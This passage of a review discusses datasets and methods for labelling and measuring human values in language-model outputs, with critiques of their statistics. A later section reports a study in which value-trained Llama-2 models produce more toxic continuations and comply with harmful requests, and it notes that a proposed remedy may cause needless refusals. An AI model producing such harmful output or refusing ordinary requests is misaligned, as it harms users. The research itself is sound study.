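A model learns from the content of its training answers, so adding a tradition label to the same answers would not change its training unless a developer used the label to select or reward some of them. Narrow labels probably limit what developers can measure and control more than what a model can express. A developer who wants to strengthen a model's humility has to find pairs of answers that differ in humility, and one who wants to avoid weakening it needs a test that includes it.

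### Varying only the label distribution

An experiment on unbalanced labels should change only how many examples each value has. None of the five studies discussed here did that. Bhatia and colleagues changed which stance the training rewarded, Arora and colleagues changed the target value, and Hu and colleagues changed the source of the examples. Chen and Shen compared interventions, and Yang and colleagues compared steering methods.

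The data from Arora and colleagues would suit such an experiment. Excluding violence and deception leaves 13 values, each with at least 2,600 pairs. A researcher could train one model on 2,600 pairs for each value, or 33,800 in total, and a second model on the same total in the original proportions, including about 10,700 pairs for empathy and 420 for discretion. Some pairs belong to several values, so the researcher would have to assign each to one value or count the overlaps.

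If the second model expressed discretion much less often than the first, without being told to, the imbalance would be the likely cause. If the two models behaved alike, that would suggest pretraining matters more. Repeating the training with different random samples would show whether any difference was larger than expected by chance. The test prompts should also include everyday requests for advice, since political essays give a model few occasions to be discreet.

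## Datasets built to cover more values

Researchers have tried three ways to build datasets that cover more values. They have put richer labels on existing texts, collected a set number of texts for each value, and trained a model to place texts in a space where similar values lie close together.

### Value vectors

FULCRA adds value labels to answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. For the first version, Yao and colleagues sampled 2,500 questions covering all the dataset's kinds of risk and took two answers to each, for 5,000 labelled answers. The published version has 20,000. Earlier value corpora such as ValueNet contain text people wrote, so FULCRA is closer to what a chatbot produces.

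Each label is a vector of ten numbers, one for each of Schwartz's original values. The number is +1 if the answer supports the value, −1 if it opposes it, and 0 if there is no clear connection. A safe/unsafe label can take two forms, and a vector can take 3¹⁰, or 59,049. An annotator might label the two festival answers like this:

| | Tradition | Benevolence | Self-direction | Stimulation | Other six |
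|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go home for the festival" | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Take the trip" | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Yao and colleagues propose aligning a model by choosing a target vector and training the model to give answers closer to that target. If a user's target matches the first row, the first answer is at distance 0 and the second is at distance √4 = 2. For a user whose target matches the second row, the distances are reversed. A safe/unsafe label gives both answers the same score for both users. But the vector doesn't record how strongly an answer expresses a value, so a passing mention of tradition and a sermon about it both get +1.

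GPT-4 did most of the labelling. It judged 58 narrower value items under five different prompts. For example, one prompt asked for all the relevant items at once, another went through them one by one, and a third told GPT-4 to act as an expert on Schwartz's theory. A majority vote combined the results. If the five results for an answer were too inconsistent, three annotators with master's degrees in psychology corrected the combined label. The published formula for consistency is

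θ = Σⱼ |vʲ − v| / (5|v|)

where vʲ is the label from prompt j, v is the combined label, and the bars mean the sum of absolute values. The annotators were to review answers with θ below 0.6. But θ is 0 when all five prompts agree, so this rule would select the answers on which GPT-4 was most consistent. The formula is presumably a misprint.

The annotators agreed with each other much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they labelled from scratch. Yao and colleagues treat this as evidence that the labels are good, but people who start from the same labels will tend to agree whether or not those labels are right.

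In the published version, Yao and colleagues report that the vectors cover existing risks and can anticipate unlisted ones, and that their alignment method, BaseAlign, performed better with less data. These results support value vectors as a training target, but relabelling can't add missing texts. FULCRA's questions are all provocations, so hedonism and stimulation now have labels but few examples. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) calculated an imbalance ratio of 18.4 for FULCRA's ten values, about twice the 9.8 they found for ValueNet.

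### Ten thousand texts per value

For VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues built a database with up to 10,000 texts for each of 32 values: 12 from Schwartz's theory, six moral foundations, seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, and seven kinds of human rights. For each value, they first took all the texts labelled with it, then filled the remaining places with randomly chosen texts. They also balanced texts that support the value with texts that oppose it.

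The database has 120,000 places for texts across the 12 Schwartz values, but the two Schwartz corpora in the collection have only about 39,000 labelled entries. On average, at most a third of the texts for a Schwartz value can have been included because of their label. The database is meant to be a scale of intensity, so it needs texts that barely express a value as well as texts that express it strongly. In a training set for a classifier, having so few texts chosen by label would be a serious flaw.

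To place the texts on the scale, five language models compared them in pairs and chose the one that more strongly supports the value. Each text went through about 30 rounds of comparison with random opponents. The Plackett-Luce model then turns the rankings into scores. It gives each text i a hidden strength θᵢ, and the probability of ranking k texts in the order 1, 2, …, k is

P = Πⱼ exp(θⱼ) / (exp(θⱼ) + exp(θⱼ₊₁) + … + exp(θₖ))

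Each factor is the chance that the next text in the order beats all those still left. If three texts have strengths 2, 1 and 0, the first comes top with probability 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73, so this order has a probability of 0.49. With only two texts, the formula becomes σ(θ₁ − θ₂), the same one that reward models use. Kim and colleagues look for the strengths that make the observed rankings most likely, and then rescale them:

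score = 10 × z / (largest |z|)

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for that value. A score of 0 therefore means average for the set, which isn't necessarily neutral, and a text scores 10 if it is the most extreme in the set, however mild it may be. If the humility set had no strongly humble texts, a moderately humble one could still score near 10. A panel of seven language models flags implausible scores for people to correct, which should catch some of these cases. Kim and colleagues also warn that scores for different values aren't comparable.

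They compared this method with simply asking language models to rate each text from −10 to 10:

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagree about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with ValueNet on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on which text is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

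Ranking is better on every measure. Many of the texts have little to do with the value, so their scores are near zero and can easily change sign, which makes the 29% less worrying than it looks. In a study with 25 people, the database scores differed from people's ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four language models.

The database also had some practical benefit. Kim and colleagues built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the data in OpinionQA, a set of survey questions. They then asked models to predict each group's most likely answer to a question:

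| Model | Told only the group | Given the value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

The gains are modest and uneven. Phi-4 improved by 13 points on religious groups, while GLM-4 got 4 points worse on regional ones. The profiles drew on some of each group's actual answers and the other prompt did not, so part of the gain may come from having that information in any form.

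Steering with more specific values sometimes gave better control. When Kim and colleagues told models to reject conformity, the answers still scored +4.7 for it. When they told models to reject its two parts, conformity to rules and conformity to other people's expectations, the score fell to −1.7. Humility has no parts in this scheme, and steering through conformity and benevolence lowered its score less than steering directly did.

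These experiments show the benefits of ranking and, in one case, of finer labels. None of them compares a dataset with 10,000 texts per value to one with unequal counts, so they don't show whether equal counts help.

### Learned value spaces

A fixed list forces each text into a category. An embedding model instead turns a text into a long list of numbers, which act as its coordinates in a space, and similar texts should end up close together. Researchers can train such a model by contrast, which means telling it which texts match. A common loss for a text a and its match b is

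L = −ln [exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(a, j)/τ)]

where s is the similarity of two texts, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over b and the texts that don't match.

Suppose τ is 0.1, the match has a similarity of 0.8, and three other texts have similarities of 0.3. The loss is 0.02. If one of the three has a similarity of 0.75 instead, the loss rises to 0.48. Training therefore pushes hardest against texts that are similar but don't match. Whether training separates fairness from equality depends on whether they are matched in the training data.

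For UniVaR, presented in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from 87 values in five well-known sources, including Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey. They had language models write about 50 questions per value, kept 4,296 questions, and added four paraphrases of each. They translated these into 25 languages, collected answers from eight models for training, and translated everything back into English, which gave about a million question-answer pairs.

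UniVaR's training treats two sets of answers as a match if they come from the same model in the same language. It therefore pulls together ChatGPT's English answers about fairness and about equality, and pushes apart ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers to the same question about fairness. This teaches UniVaR to recognise whose values an answer expresses, but doesn't reward it for recognising which value the answer is about.

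UniVaR correctly identified the model and language behind a single answer 20.4% of the time, choosing from 127 combinations by comparing the answer with its nearest neighbours. The best ordinary embedding reached 4.0%, and chance is 0.8%. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions largely unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, so UniVaR isn't relying only on each model's general writing style. It may still be picking up habits that appear mainly in answers to sensitive questions, such as how much a model hedges.

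Kim and colleagues' embedding model, HIVES, learns from texts labelled with values, which are arranged in hierarchies where broad values branch into narrower ones. Seven language models vote on where each text belongs, one level at a time, and people settle the unresolved cases. Training applies a contrastive loss at every level. Two texts match at a level if they follow the same branch down to that level and both support, or both oppose, the value.

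In the hierarchy for Moral Foundations Theory, fairness and equality are separate virtues under one foundation. A text supporting fairness and a text supporting equality match at the upper level but not at the lower one, so training should place them near each other but not in the same spot. The hierarchy for Schwartz's theory doesn't list fairness and equality separately, so a model can't learn the difference from the Schwartz corpora.

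HIVES scored over 20% higher than both UniVaR and the embedding model it was built from on a test of whether similarities follow the value hierarchy. The comparison with UniVaR is a little unfair, because UniVaR was never trained to follow a hierarchy. The score also averages hard comparisons, such as fairness and equality, together with easy ones, such as fairness and purity. On a map of the similarities, fairness, justice and reciprocity cluster together. HIVES probably separates close values better than earlier models do, but the average score doesn't show how often it confuses fairness with equality.

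The test also conflicts with the training. The test rewards a model for placing a text that supports fairness closer to one that opposes fairness than to one that supports equality. The training loss pulls the two supporting texts together at the upper level but never pulls the opposing text toward them, so a model could score lower on the test by doing exactly what the training rewards.

Learned spaces still depend on lists. UniVaR's questions come from 87 values, and HIVES begins with four theories. To connect the theories, Kim and colleagues grouped all the texts into about 500 clusters, then merged near-duplicates and deleted any cluster with fewer than five good examples, which left 274. A value that appears in only a few texts can disappear at that step, much as it would from a label list.

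### Labels and the people who hold the values

All these datasets rely on someone's judgement of which value a text expresses. Han and colleagues asked whether people who hold a value agree with the texts labelled with it. They had 40 people respond to each one of 20 texts from ValueNet and 20 from FULCRA. For ValueNet, people said whether they would do or say what the text describes. For FULCRA, they rated how likely they were to respond as the chatbot did. Everyone also filled in Schwartz's standard questionnaire about their own values.

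| | ValueNet | FULCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Texts tested | 20 | 20 |
| Responses correlated with at least one value | 9 | 11 |
| Responses correlated with the labelled value | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |

In one case, ValueNet labels the scenario "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" with universalism, but people who cared more about universalism were less likely to say they would do it.

The test is too weak to support Han and colleagues' conclusion that the other labels probably reflect annotators' biases and stereotypes. It checks each text against ten values and counts correlations above 0.3 that are significant at the 5% level. If people's responses had nothing to do with their values, about 8 of 20 texts would still correlate with at least one value by chance, assuming the ten scores were independent. The observed 9 and 11 are barely higher. With 40 people, the test would also miss a true correlation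 of 0.3 about half the time. With only 20 texts per dataset, the true rate of agreement could be as high as about 25% for ValueNet and 32% for FULCRA.

Expressing a value also differs from appealing to the people who hold it. "Go home for the festival" expresses tradition, but people with no interest in tradition may agree because they love their parents. Almost everyone would reject a chatbot's price list for hitmen, so ratings of that answer could hardly correlate with anything. Perceived values are the right labels for a classifier that detects what a text expresses. Han's criticism matters more when researchers use the texts as a questionnaire to find out which values a model holds.

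Value Portrait is meant for that second purpose. Han and colleagues selected 104 questions from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. An average of 46 people rated each of the 520 answers on how similar it was to their own thoughts. An answer counts as a measure of a value if its ratings correlate with that value at 0.3 or more.

This method labels texts without anyone guessing what they mean, and its largest imbalance ratio, 3.7, is much lower than FULCRA's. But some of its labels are hard to believe. For example, the ratings of an answer that advises a lonely person to contact family and old friends correlated at +0.49 with achievement, −0.40 with tradition and −0.34 with benevolence.

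Chance probably explains many such results. Han and colleagues say that 46 people are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability, but the standard formula requires about 85, and 46 would be enough only for a correlation of 0.4. They calculated 5,200 correlations with values and found 549 that passed the threshold, whether positive or negative. About 220 would pass by chance if none of the relationships were real, so up to 40% of the labels could be noise.

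When an answer correlates with two values in the same direction, the two are usually neighbours on Schwartz's circle. The paper cites this as evidence that the labels are sound, but noise would produce much the same pattern, because people who score high on one value tend to score high on its neighbours. An answer that correlates with universalism by chance would often correlate with benevolence too.

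### What generators add

Language models can write any number of examples of a rare value, as GPT-4o-mini did for C-Voice. Han and colleagues first tried this for Value Portrait by telling GPT-4o to answer as a person deeply guided by a given value. Only 9 of the 80 answers (11%) correlated with the intended value among human raters. When the value was power, GPT-4o advised a lonely person to build connections with influential circles and gain recognition to raise their social standing. Han and colleagues found this answer forced, and it may not reflect how people who value power think.

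A classifier trained on a dataset full of such answers could learn an exaggerated version of each value, even if every value had the same number of examples. It might rely on phrases like "social standing" and miss a more ordinary wish to be in charge.

Generators also exaggerate differences between groups. Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o various personas, measured their values with Value Portrait, and compared the results with survey data from 37,498 Europeans:

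| Difference | GPT-4o's personas | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition, men minus women | +0.58 | −0.11 |
| Conformity, men minus women | +0.51 | 0.02 (size only) |
| Hedonism, left minus right | +0.74 | +0.03 |

The exact figures are doubtful because the labels are noisy, and the survey used a different instrument. Still, a developer who generated texts from "conservative men" to get more examples of tradition could easily get texts that reflect GPT-4o's stereotype of such men.

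Kim and colleagues used seven models to label texts and five to rank them, which reduces the influence of any one model. But the models share much of their training text and may also miss the same things. If all seven fail to label humility in understated texts, their labels will match, and nobody will send those texts to a person for review.

### Whose list is it?

A dataset with the same number of texts for each label has more texts about values that are split into several labels, such as universalism, which has three in Schwartz's refined theory. In the VALUEFLOW database, duties and rights account for 14 of the 32 sets, or up to 140,000 texts, while tradition has one set of 10,000.

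Such lists cover some cultures' concerns more fully than others'. Ross's seven duties include gratitude and keeping promises, but not respect for parents, which is central to Confucian ethics. "Duty to respect parents" is among the 158 plainly worded duties collected to train HIVES, but it doesn't have its own set in the database. Kim and colleagues, who collected the duties, also tried extending their framework to Buddhist values and to Chinese, Korean and Arabic.

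Cahyawijaya and colleagues drew on several theories because they thought the ten or 19 values of any one theory were too few. They say their list isn't exhaustive and that a complete list of human values may be impossible. Using more sources helps, but one of their criteria was "well cited", and values that few researchers have studied are unlikely to meet it.

The makeup of the participant group can also narrow a dataset. Value Portrait's raters all answered in English, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that the group had little ethnic diversity. Their method depends on how ratings vary among participants. If nearly all participants feel the same way about a value, few texts will correlate with it, and the value will seem hard to measure.

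### Side effects on safety

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, tested whether training a model to hold particular value priorities makes it less safe. They used the ValueEval arguments to train 154 versions of Llama-2 7B, each with a different profile of Schwartz's ten values. In 14 extreme profiles, one value or one group of related values was very important and the rest were unimportant. The other 140 profiles came from respondents to a European survey. The table shows how often the models continued provocative sentences in a toxic way, and how often they wrote something negative about a disfavoured group.

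| Model | Toxic | Negative about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained to summarise dialogues (SAMSum) | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Told about values in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Trained on value profiles (average) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

The rise in toxicity is large, and toxic training data doesn't explain it, since only five of over 8,000 texts scored above 50% for toxicity. Choi and colleagues attribute the rise to the values themselves. But the 30.9% figure is an average over all the profiles, including those that favour benevolence or security, and describing values in the prompt barely raised toxicity. It seems at least as likely that training a model to argue for and against positions makes its output more combative. Training on the same arguments without value profiles would test this.

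Choi and colleagues' evidence about particular values comes from harmful requests, sorted by type of risk. Models that gave more weight to hedonism complied more often with requests involving sexual content or physical harm. More weight on power went with more hate speech but less deception, and more weight on achievement went with less hate speech. They support these links with psychological research on people. However, they examined 250 possible links between ten values and 25 risk categories, and about a dozen would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Some of the links are also odd. For example, more weight on universalism, which includes tolerance and concern for everyone, went with more deception.

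As a remedy, they told the models to disregard the value linked to a risk. GPT-4o then scored the responses to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Risk (linked value) | Original Llama-2, no extra prompt | Value-trained, no extra prompt | "Be safe" | "Disregard the value" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
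| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

For the value-trained models, shown in the last three columns, telling the model to disregard the value worked slightly better than telling it to be safe. For three newer models without value training, the safety prompt worked better in seven of nine comparisons. None of the prompts told a model to disregard an unrelated value, so it is unclear whether the choice of value matters. Any instruction to hold something back might make a model more cautious.

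The table also weakens the main claim. Choi and colleagues chose the three risks for their strong links to values, but without extra prompts, the value-trained models were slightly less harmful than the original Llama-2 on all three. Value training made the models more toxic when they continued sentences, but not more willing to carry out these harmful requests.

The remedy could have a side effect that these tests don't measure. A model that ignores self-direction may refuse more requests for adult content, but it may also give worse advice to someone who wants to skip the family festival and travel. Harm labels avoid this problem because developers can use them to discourage harmful answers without suppressing a value in other answers.

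### What equal counts buy

Equal counts are most useful for measurement. They make a classifier's test scores about equally precise for every value, and Value Portrait's scoring shows another benefit. A model's score for a value is its average rating on that value's texts minus its average rating on all texts. Suppose a model gives benevolence texts an average of 5 and power texts an average of 3, and the test covers only these two values:

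| Benevolence texts per power text | Average of all texts | Benevolence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3.7 | 4.57 | +0.43 | −1.57 |

The model is the same in both rows, but it appears to give benevolence less weight in the second. The order of the values and the gap between them don't change, so this difference matters mainly when researchers compare scores from different tests. Averaging the scores value by value would solve the problem without new texts.

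The benefit for training depends on where the additional examples come from. New texts by people who express humility in different ways would give a classifier more to learn from. Random texts wouldn't add examples of humility, and generated texts might show humility only as one model portrays it.

Equal counts don't show how much people care about each value. A researcher who treated the VALUEFLOW database as a sample of human opinion would conclude that people value humility as much as security and oppose benevolence as often as they support it, but both results would come from the sampling rules. A chatbot fine-tuned to reproduce these texts could learn the same proportions and might argue against benevolence about as often as for it.
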